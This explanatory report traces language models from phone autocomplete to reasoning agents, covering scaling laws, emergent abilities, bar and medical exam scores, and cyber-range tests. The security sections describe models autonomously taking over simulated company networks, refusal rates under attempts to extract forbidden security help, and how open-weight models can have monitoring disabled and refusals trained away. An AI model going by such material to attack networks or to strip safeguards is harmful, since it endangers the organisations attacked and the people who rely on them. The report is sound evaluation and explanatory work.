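# The growth of AI capabilities from autocomplete to professional exams and cybersecurity, and what it means for forecasting and risk assessment

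## Background: autocomplete, professional exams and security tests

A language model is a computer program trained to predict the next piece of text, which lets it produce text. Around 2016, most people encountered language models as autocomplete, which suggested a few words above a phone keyboard or a ready-made reply under an email. By 2026, language models pass many professional licensing exams, and some can break into computer networks. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, announced that two models from the US company OpenAI had taken over a simulated company network with strong technical protections. The models had no human help, but no security staff were working against them, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

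OpenAI built both as general-purpose models, and people use the same model unchanged for exams, programming and security work. Each of the autocomplete products did only one small job. The two generations share the underlying task of predicting what comes next.

### Predicting the next word

The simplest language model is little more than a table of counts. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives an example based on 9,332 sentences from users of a program that gave restaurant advice in Berkeley, California. To predict the word after "I want", the model uses only the last word, "want", which occurs 927 times in the collection. The probability of each possible next word is the share of those 927 cases in which it followed "want".

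| Candidate | Times it followed "want" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| to | 608 | 608 ÷ 927 = 0.66 |
| chinese | 6 | 6 ÷ 927 = 0.0065 |
| lunch | 5 | 5 ÷ 927 = 0.0054 |

So the model suggests "to", and the remaining third of the probability goes to other words. Such counts reflect more than grammar. "Chinese" followed "want" six times and "english" only once, probably because of what people in Berkeley liked to eat.

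A program that predicts the next word can also write, by adding a predicted word to the text and then predicting again from that word. In the same collection, "eat" followed "to" in 28% of cases, and "lunch" followed "eat" in 5.6%. The chance that "want" continues as "to eat lunch" is therefore 0.66 × 0.28 × 0.056, or about one in a hundred. Today's language models mostly write in the same loop, but they work in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word.

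Models that count words this way are called n-gram models, after the run of n words that they count. Their weakness is that they use only the last few words. Looking further back would help, but people keep producing new sentences, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small to give good counts for entire sentences. SwiftKey, a popular phone keyboard, used the last two words, so after "Meet you at the" it based its suggestions on "at the" and offered "moment", "end" and "same". The company's experimental replacement used the whole phrase and offered "airport", "hotel" and "office" (Engadget, *SwiftKey's latest keyboard is powered by a neural network*, 2015).

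A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, example by example, to improve the output. SwiftKey's network turned each word into a numerical code, and words that fit into similar places in a sentence received similar codes. The code for "meet" ended up close to those for "met", "speak" and "chat". The network could therefore make a sensible guess about a phrase that nobody had typed before, for which a table of counts has no entry.

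### Autocomplete products, 2015 to 2018

SwiftKey released its neural keyboard as a separate test app in October 2015. The keyboard reached the company's main app in September 2016, according to Android Police (2016). Google was more cautious with Gboard. According to *The Machine Intelligence Behind Gboard* (Beaufays and Riley, 2017), it used a neural network to work out which key a user meant to press, but still relied on n-grams for the words. Beaufays and Riley acknowledged that Gboard's suggestions could seem unintuitive or of little use. Gboard had over 1 billion installs in 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), a paper on the keyboard's search suggestions.

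People also encountered text prediction in email. In November 2015 Google launched Smart Reply, which offered short answers to incoming messages. One neural network turned the message into a list of numbers, and a second used that list to produce a reply one word at a time. An early prototype answered "I love you" to almost anything. Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) explains that the engineers had trained the system to produce likely responses, and "I love you" is very common in emails. They fixed the problem by giving lower scores to replies that are common everywhere, so that a reply had to suit the message.

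In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) restricted the finished product to responses they had prepared in advance, because the most likely reply could be ungrammatical, too familiar or offensive. Another network decided whether to suggest any replies at all. With these limits, Smart Reply assisted with 10% of the replies that people sent on their phones from Inbox, Google's email app at the time.

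In May 2018, Google introduced Smart Compose, which finished users' sentences as they typed. *Smart Compose* (Wu, 2018) describes a network that predicted the next word from the words already typed, the subject line and the email being answered, rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers. According to *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the system had to respond to nine in ten requests within 60 milliseconds. The data consisted of about 8 billion English messages, most of them for training and the rest for testing.

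Gmail showed a suggestion only when the model's confidence passed a set level, and the researchers applied a similar filter before scoring their tests. One-word suggestions then matched what the person actually wrote about 85% of the time, and five-word suggestions matched 32% to 44% of the time, depending on the network. The method could predict little more than a few words of routine phrasing. In 2015, the idea that such software might write a whole message was bold enough for a headline in The Next Web, *SwiftKey's new app could one day write entire emails for you*.

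### What a licensing exam is for

Licensing exams are meant to protect the public by helping to decide who may enter a profession. *Testing Basics* (2017), a research brief on the US bar exam, describes the exam as a way to identify people who are not ready for entry-level practice. A candidate who passes has met a minimum standard but may not be a good lawyer. According to McKinley and Donahue in the bar examiners' own magazine, 41 US jurisdictions use the main version, the Uniform Bar Examination.

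No exam can cover everything a professional needs to know, so examiners ask a limited number of questions and infer from the answers how much the candidate knows of the rest. *Testing Basics* acknowledges that the bar exam cannot realistically assess all the knowledge and skills a new lawyer needs, and that passing it is not sufficient on its own.

Inferring competence from an exam pass works tolerably well for people because the exam is only one of several checks. Doctors treat patients under supervision before they practise alone, and accountants usually need a period of supervised work. Lawyers in the United States rely more on law school than on apprenticeship, but bar examiners also check each applicant's background and character, as the American Bar Association explains. A language model that passes the written exam has gone through none of these other checks.

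Even for people, the link between professional exams and professional work is disputed. *Building a Better Bar*, a study of what new lawyers need, found that after more than a century of bar exams, the profession still had no agreed, evidence-based definition of minimum competence. It argues that without one, nobody can know whether the exam measures competence or merely keeps people out. McKinley and Donahue defend the exam's relevance but acknowledge that the complaint persists.

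When researchers give language models an exam, it becomes a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Two common problems with benchmarks are contamination and saturation. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. It inflates scores, since the model may be repeating what it was trained on. Saturation occurs when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. A saturated exam can still show that a model clears the pass mark, but not which of two strong models is better, or by how much.

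### Attack and defence in computer security

Offensive security work means finding flaws in computer systems and exploiting them. A flaw may be a mistake in code or a careless setting, such as a storage folder left open to the internet. Exploiting a flaw means using it to make the system do something its owner never allowed. The most prized flaws are zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. One flaw is rarely enough to take over a company's network. An intruder who gets into one machine typically looks there for passwords, uses them to reach the next machine, and repeats this until they gain an account that controls the whole network. Criminals do this, and so do professional testers hired by the companies they test.

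Defensive work involves a wider range of tasks. In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, repeated its advice to organisations (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). They should take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, find and fix flaws within hours, and watch continuously for intruders. They should also be able to cut off and restore an affected system while keeping essential services running.

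Attackers and defenders overlap most in the search for flaws. Both look for faults such as an open storage folder, which an attacker would exploit and the owner would fix. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given date, to look for faulty settings in its own research platform. Defenders who know how intruders move through a network also know where to put alarms.

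Once a flaw is found, an attacker has to turn it into a working attack, while a defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine, which can take longer than finding the flaw did. So a model that finds flaws equally well for both sides may not help them equally.

One of the two main kinds of test that researchers use to measure offensive cybersecurity skill is the capture-the-flag task, in which a contestant recovers a hidden string of characters from a deliberately flawed system. These tasks are cheap to run and easy to score. The best models succeeded on under 9% of the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level security tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

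The other kind of test is the cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or models can try out a multi-step attack or defence. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute built its own ranges because capture-the-flag tasks are short, not very realistic, and seldom include the monitoring that an attacker would have to get past. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network (Computing, *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*).

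To attempt such a range, a model has to work as an agent instead of only answering questions. An agent works in a loop, issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The software that gives the model tools, memory and this loop is called the scaffold. Testers also set a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task. AISI allowed 2.5 million per task in one set of security tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). A result can therefore change with the scaffold or the budget as well as the model.

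Because models keep scoring near the maximum on tests, researchers also measure ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The doubling time is how long a quantity such as the time horizon takes to double. If the horizon grows from one hour to two in eight months, the doubling time is eight months.

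Developers use test results to help decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The level of ability at which a developer's policy requires them is called a capability threshold. OpenAI has a cybersecurity threshold that it calls Critical. A model can reach it by finding zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems and building working attacks that exploit them, without human involvement. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached that level.

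Safeguards are the refusals, monitoring and access limits that developers use to prevent misuse of a released model. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden security help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These safeguards work only while the developer controls access. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so they can also switch off the monitoring and train the refusals away.

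### Milestones, 2016 to December 2026

| Date | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | SwiftKey brings neural word prediction to its main phone keyboard | Android Police |
| May 2018 | Google introduces Smart Compose, which finishes sentences in Gmail | Wu |
| 2023 | The best models succeed on under 9% of AISI's apprentice-level security tasks | UK government |
| 2025 | Success on those tasks reaches about 50%, and a model completes an expert-level task for the first time | UK government |
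| 2025 | Models outperform PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests in biology and chemistry | UK government |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview completes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Computing |
| August 2026 | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra reaches its Critical level for cybersecurity | OpenAI |
| December 2026 | AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range | Help Net Security |

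## How next-word prediction became exam answers and independent action

The models that took over AISI's simulated network began much as the phone keyboards did, with training to predict text. Their developers then added other kinds of training, and software that turns a model's text into actions. One exam question makes the changes easier to follow. Here is a made-up one from accounting:

> A company buys a machine on 1 July for $10,000. It expects to use the machine for four years and then sell it for $2,000. If the machine loses the same value every year, how much depreciation belongs in the first calendar year? (A) $1,000 (B) $1,250 (C) $2,000 (D) $2,500

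The answer is A. The machine loses $8,000 over four years, or $2,000 a year, and the company owned it for half of the first year. Forgetting the resale value gives B, forgetting the half-year gives C, and forgetting both gives D.

### Pretraining on large text collections

Developers call the first stage pretraining. The input is a huge collection of text, cut into tokens. At every position the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The number that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is

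loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

and the training program averages it over all the tokens.

The table of counts from the Berkeley restaurant sentences, for example, gave "to" a probability of 0.66 after "want", "eat" 0.28 after "to", and "lunch" 0.056 after "eat". The losses are 0.42, 1.27 and 2.88, which average 1.52. If a better model gave "lunch" a probability of 0.56, the average would fall to 0.76. It would reach zero only if every token got a probability of 1, which can't happen with real text because people could usually have written something else.

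Nobody has to label the text, so developers can train models on almost anything people have written. Predicting the text also takes more than grammar. For example, a model can reliably predict the number at the end of a worked solution in an accounting textbook only if it has memorised the page or its parameters encode something like the arithmetic.

Most of today's language models use a kind of network called the Transformer, introduced in 2017. For each token, components called attention heads calculate how much weight to give every earlier token. A Transformer can therefore connect "first calendar year" with "1 July" many words earlier, which a table of two-word counts can't do because it only records adjacent words.

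Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To get its answer to a multiple-choice exam question, researchers give it the question followed by "Answer:" and compare the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D. If B gets the highest probability, 0.31, and A gets 0.28, the model's answer is B, and it gets no credit if the correct answer is A. The model has to do any arithmetic in one pass through the network, without writing down intermediate results. If the researchers let it keep writing, it might produce another exam question, since that is how exam papers usually continue.

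### More text, more parameters, more computing

For a few years, the main change in language models was their size. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

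Developers had reason to expect larger training runs to produce better models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss falls as a power law as the model, the data and the computation used in training ("compute") grow. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, so the gains are steady but become very expensive. If that percentage were 11, a loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute and to 2.38 with a hundred times.

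OpenAI used such a curve to forecast GPT-4's final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models, where L is the loss, C is the compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The forecast was accurate, even though the smaller models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute.

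Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to use the compute has held up less well. They recommended training very large models on relatively little text, but later work on a model called Chinchilla found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the earlier estimates were wrong partly because they were based on such small models.

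A model's loss is related to its exam scores, though the two measure different things. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, including law. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than guessing on MMLU, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ clearly did better. On the machine question, a model trained at larger scale would tend to give more probability to A and less to B.

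### Examples in the prompt

Adapting a pretrained model to a new task used to mean fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that GPT-3 could often perform new tasks without fine-tuning. They put examples into the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, and added a new question at the end. The prompt typically had room for 10 to 100 examples. The model's parameters did not change, and it answered by continuing the pattern in the examples.

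On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller models did.

If the question about the machine follows a few solved accounting questions, each answered with a letter, the model will put nearly all its probability on A, B, C and D, though it may still pick the wrong one. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from such examples or only recognises one from its training. Either way, a single model could now do many different jobs, which none of the autocomplete products could.

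### Training on instructions and human preferences

Most people don't want to write out ten examples before they ask a question, and instruction tuning removes the need. Developers continue training the model, still with cross-entropy loss, on tasks phrased as instructions and paired with good answers. The model then responds sensibly to instructions for tasks outside that training. Wei and colleagues report that in one study, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon made it work with smaller models of a different design.

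Training on human preferences changes a language model's objective from predicting the next word to producing responses that people prefer. People compare different responses to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly with the second network. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. It deals with the problem that the most likely text is often not what anyone wants, which led Smart Reply's prototype to suggest "I love you".

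A user can now type in the machine question with no examples and get "A, $1,000" with a short explanation, but the model may be no better at accounting. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions before and after preference training, the two versions did equally well on average. The company concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the comparison is useful because both versions had the same pretraining.

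### Writing out the reasoning

The machine question takes three steps of arithmetic, and a model that answers with a single letter has to do all three inside the network. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with many sequential steps may need a network with at least about as many layers. A model can avoid this limit by writing the steps down. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the $8,000 is already in the text when the model has to divide it by four.

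At first researchers encouraged step-by-step reasoning by including worked solutions in the prompt, a technique they named chain-of-thought prompting. Even adding "Let's think step by step" worked reasonably well, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). In the results Wei and colleagues collected, worked solutions beat ordinary prompts only in models with around 100 billion parameters.

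Developers then began to train models directly for multi-step reasoning, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or code with tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem. The program marks the final answers, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. Because training optimises the share of attempts that end correctly, nobody needs to write example reasoning for the model to copy. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, attributes the multi-step abilities of these "reasoning models" to large-scale training of this kind, combined with search while the model is answering.

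A reasoning model given the machine question might first write that $10,000 less $2,000 is $8,000, and that a quarter of this is $2,000. It might initially choose C, then go back to the wording, take the "1 July" date into account, halve the figure and answer A.

The first reasoning models came out in late 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. Every model that set a new high on this scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, scored 2.09, below the 2.16 of o1-mini, the small version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. For comparison, the original GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

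Training that checks only the final answer can reward bad reasoning. On a four-option question, a worthless argument will reach the right letter about a quarter of the time. Errors also build up over a long chain of reasoning. If each step had a 99% chance of being right and the model never corrected itself, a 50-step chain would be sound only 61% of the time. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes chains that read well at every step but fail because the model dropped an early condition or misapplied a rule halfway. Reasoning models do correct themselves, so this calculation underestimates their reliability, but a longer chain still doesn't guarantee a right answer.

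### Tools and the agent loop

An agent still produces only text, but the scaffold treats some of that text as commands. The scaffold first gives the model a task and a list of tools. When the model writes a command in the agreed format, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then predicts what comes next from all the text so far. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget.

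During a long task, the text can grow longer than the model can take in. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI set-up in which the scaffold replaced earlier parts of the text with a summary the model wrote once the text passed 130,000 tokens. The agent can then carry on, but it loses any detail the summary left out.

An agent could do the sum for the machine question in a short Python program, but this would have little benefit. On a computer network, an agent needs the loop because the model can't learn from training which machines a particular company has. It has to run a command that lists them and use the result to choose its next step. Running the loop doesn't train the model, but developers can also use capture-the-flag tasks for reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether the model has recovered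 the hidden string.

### What run time adds to training

Long reasoning and long agent runs both use run-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. A model's parameters stay the same while it works, so if the same model does better with a larger token budget, the whole gain comes from run-time compute.

McFadyen and colleagues measured such gains in up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They raised token budgets to 10 to 1,000 times the usual size and let models submit up to 999 answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they raised the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. The models had no tools on this exam, so any gain could come only from more written reasoning and more attempts. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on this exam, on advanced mathematics and on security tasks, but they rose less on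 some other benchmarks.

Part of the gain came from feedback that exam candidates don't get. In one version of the experiment, the scaffold marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so the model could solve any four-option question in at most four tries. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but feedback still mattered more on that exam than on most of the other benchmarks. In a second version, the model got no feedback and had to decide when it was finished.

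The gains from training and from run time interact. Newer models generally made better use of large run-time budgets than older ones, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Part of the benefit of better training seems to come from using run time well, so a test with a small budget can miss it.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the small ones. Their examples included MMLU and three-digit arithmetic. The arithmetic scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero up to a certain size and then jumped. If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests on smaller models may give no warning.

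In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring rule. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is right. If a model has a chance p of getting each digit right, independently of the others, its chance of earning credit is p⁵, so a steady rise in p can look like a sudden jump in the score.

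| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 3.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 4.95 |

The first two improvements in per-digit accuracy are the same size, but the first adds 14 points to the exam score and the second adds 42. Multiple-choice scoring hides progress in a different way. On the machine question, a model that gives the correct answer, A, a probability of 0.28 and B 0.31 gets no marks, while one that gives A 0.32 and B 0.31 gets full marks.

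Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. With more test questions, they could see that even the small models scored slightly above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match.

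Critics of this explanation accept that scoring rules can exaggerate a jump in performance but dispute that they account for every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. The probability that models assigned to the correct option, a measure with no right-or-wrong cutoff, also began to rise sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

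In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied how chance affects whether a model acquires an ability. They took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers at random in 80 different ways, and trained each copy further on the same mixture of news text and MMLU questions. The copies split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of loss. When they repeated the experiment with a model three times as large, all the copies learned the format. On this account, the chance that a model acquires an ability grows smoothly with size, although any one model either has the ability or doesn't.

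*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible mechanism for sudden gains in ability. The researchers gave small models the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and checked whether they predicted 9. The probability of 9 stayed tiny for much of training and then rose sharply, at a different moment in each run and earlier on average in larger models. At that moment, several attention heads had learned to attend either to the previous token or to the token that had followed the current one the first time it appeared. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability.

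Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation fits long sums very well, but the later experiments are good evidence that real jumps happen too. The two that compared different random starts used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, because training a frontier model dozens of times would cost far too much. The dispute matters less for risk assessment than it first appears, because break-ins and licensing exams both have thresholds for success, and smooth progress toward a threshold gives a warning only if somebody measures it. For some programming problems, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but it acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict.

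### Compute or better methods?

Researchers measure improvements in methods by how much less training compute a model needs to reach the same performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It found that compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. The compute used to train those models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Methods mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold.

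Ho and colleagues estimate a larger role for better methods. They find that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction. With compute held constant, better methods would have raised capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, more than half of the 0.55 points the best models gained.

The two estimates cover different periods and tests. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new, and come mainly from one benchmark. Ho and colleagues include later reasoning models and count the improvement from them as a better method. Neither estimate accounts for run-time compute, so some of the apparent improvement in method may come from longer answers that use more compute.

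Gundlach and colleagues question whether anyone can separate the two causes. They rebuilt older training methods and compared them with modern ones in small models. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the type of network it replaced to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The switch to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which both save more compute as models grow, made up 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure is a long extrapolation, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. If it is roughly right, much of the benefit of better methods went to developers who could already afford the most compute.

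## Results on law, medicine and finance exams

Researchers, rather than examining boards, run most of the tests behind the claim that language models pass professional exams. They usually work from official questions or close equivalents. They choose the prompt, the tools and often how answers are marked, and any of these choices can turn a fail into a pass.

### How a model sits an exam

Researchers can buy exam questions, download past papers or ask examiners to write new questions. For *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025), Witherspoon, Aye and Hao bought sample exams from the association that certifies privacy specialists. For *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (2025), Hong, Kim and colleagues downloaded the latest papers for most of 14 Korean professional licences from government websites. Past papers carry a risk of contamination, because models may have been trained on them. For a 2026 test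 on the Thai bar exam, three examiners wrote new questions that no model could have been trained on.

A program then sends each question to the model as text, with a prompt that usually gives the type of exam and the answer format. In the privacy tests, researchers told the model that it was a certified US privacy professional and asked for a one-letter answer and an explanation of under 150 words. If a question includes a picture, researchers describe it in words, leave the question out, or choose a model that can process images.

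The prompt can affect scores a good deal. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. It got 70.9% right with only "Please answer the following question" before each question, and 79.5% with worked examples and the best settings he had found. He estimated that these scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles of people taking the exam for the first time.

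In a closed-book test, the model can use only what its parameters encode. Some researchers instead let it use reference works, usually through retrieval. A program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Human candidates usually take these exams without books. Martínez argues that even a closed-book test is close to an open-book one for a model trained on so much text.

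An answer key is enough to mark multiple-choice questions, but the result may still need converting to the official scale. The Uniform Bar Examination, the main US bar exam, has 200 multiple-choice questions worth 200 points in total, plus six essays and two practical writing tasks worth another 200. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, or about 151 questions. He multiplied this by 190/200 to get about 144, then used a chart based on official data to convert that to 158 points.

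Some exams have more than one pass mark. Most of the Korean licences require an average of 60% and at least 40% in every subject. In Hong and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on (78.1% against 77.7%). But o1 passed the exams for 10 of the 14 licences and Claude passed 12, because o1's marks were less even across subjects.

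### The US bar exam

In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of a practice multiple-choice section correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Less than three months later, OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers".

Katz, Bommarito and two co-authors ran that simulation and reported a total of 297 out of 400 in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). Martínez uses 298, the sum of 158 for the multiple-choice questions and 140 for the written work. The most common pass mark is 270, so GPT-4 passed comfortably on either figure.

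The claim about the top 10% is much weaker. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and Martínez found no source for the figure in OpenAI's technical report. He found a footnote in an early draft of Katz and colleagues' paper saying that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration".

The best-known charts come from Illinois, which published them for its own, similar exam until 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 new ones. On the converted scale, the state's median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on the latest July chart.

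July candidates include repeaters too, about 23% of them nationally, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compares with first-time candidates alone. No official distribution exists for this group, and he had to make several assumptions:

- Scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
- First-time candidates average 143.8 on the written work, as they do on the multiple-choice questions, because the examiners scale the written marks to match. Their average total is therefore 287.6.
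- On each half of the exam, first-time candidates' scores are as spread out as those of all July candidates.
- New York's pass rate gives the spread of total scores.

The last step uses the formula

σ = (x − μ) / z

where σ is the standard deviation (a measure of spread), x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations from the average at which the observed share of candidates would fail.

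Martínez's final estimate implies a standard deviation of about 34 points among first-time candidates. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.31 standard deviations, above their average, which would put it ahead of 62% of them if scores are normally distributed. About 30% would score below 270 and fail. Out of every 100 first-time candidates, GPT-4 would therefore outscore 32 of the 70 who pass, which puts it at about the 46th percentile of that group. Martínez reports the 45th percentile in his results but the 48th in his abstract.

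| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The third assumption may not hold. If first-time candidates' scores vary less than those of the whole July group, GPT-4's multiple-choice percentile should be higher than Martínez estimates and its written percentile lower. The 15th percentile in the bottom row is also approximate, because he counted everyone with a written score of at least 135, which is not quite the same as everyone who passed.

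The written score is less certain than the multiple-choice score. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result almost exactly in 50 runs. He points out that official essay graders follow detailed guidelines, train for the work and first mark 30 practice essays to align their standards. Katz and colleagues marked GPT-4's essays themselves, knowing that a model had written them. They compared the essays with good answers published by the state of Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. If the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half of the exam.

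Katz and colleagues had already partly answered this criticism in their paper. They acknowledged that marking essays involves judgement, but thought an error large enough to change the overall result was unlikely because they had published the answers and used several reviewers. Independent lawyers who marked some of the essays without knowing who wrote them gave the same scores or higher. Martínez accepts that GPT-4 passed, since the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong to bring its score below 270.

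The 90th percentile poorly describes how GPT-4 compares with people trying to become lawyers. The July and first-time figures are much better, but even these mean less than they would on a university entrance test, because candidates gain little from scoring far above the pass mark. The improvement over GPT-3.5 is very large on any of these measures. Martínez places GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates.

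### Medical licensing questions

The longest series of results in medicine comes from MedQA, a benchmark of thousands of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *What Disease Does This Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark and reported a best score of 36.7% on the English questions. A Google model reached 67.6% in late 2022, and Med-PaLM 2, which Google had adapted for medicine, reached 86.5% in 2023. A person needs roughly 60% to pass the real exam.

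GPT-4 reached passing marks on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination in 2023 without any medical fine-tuning, according to the survey of earlier work in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026).

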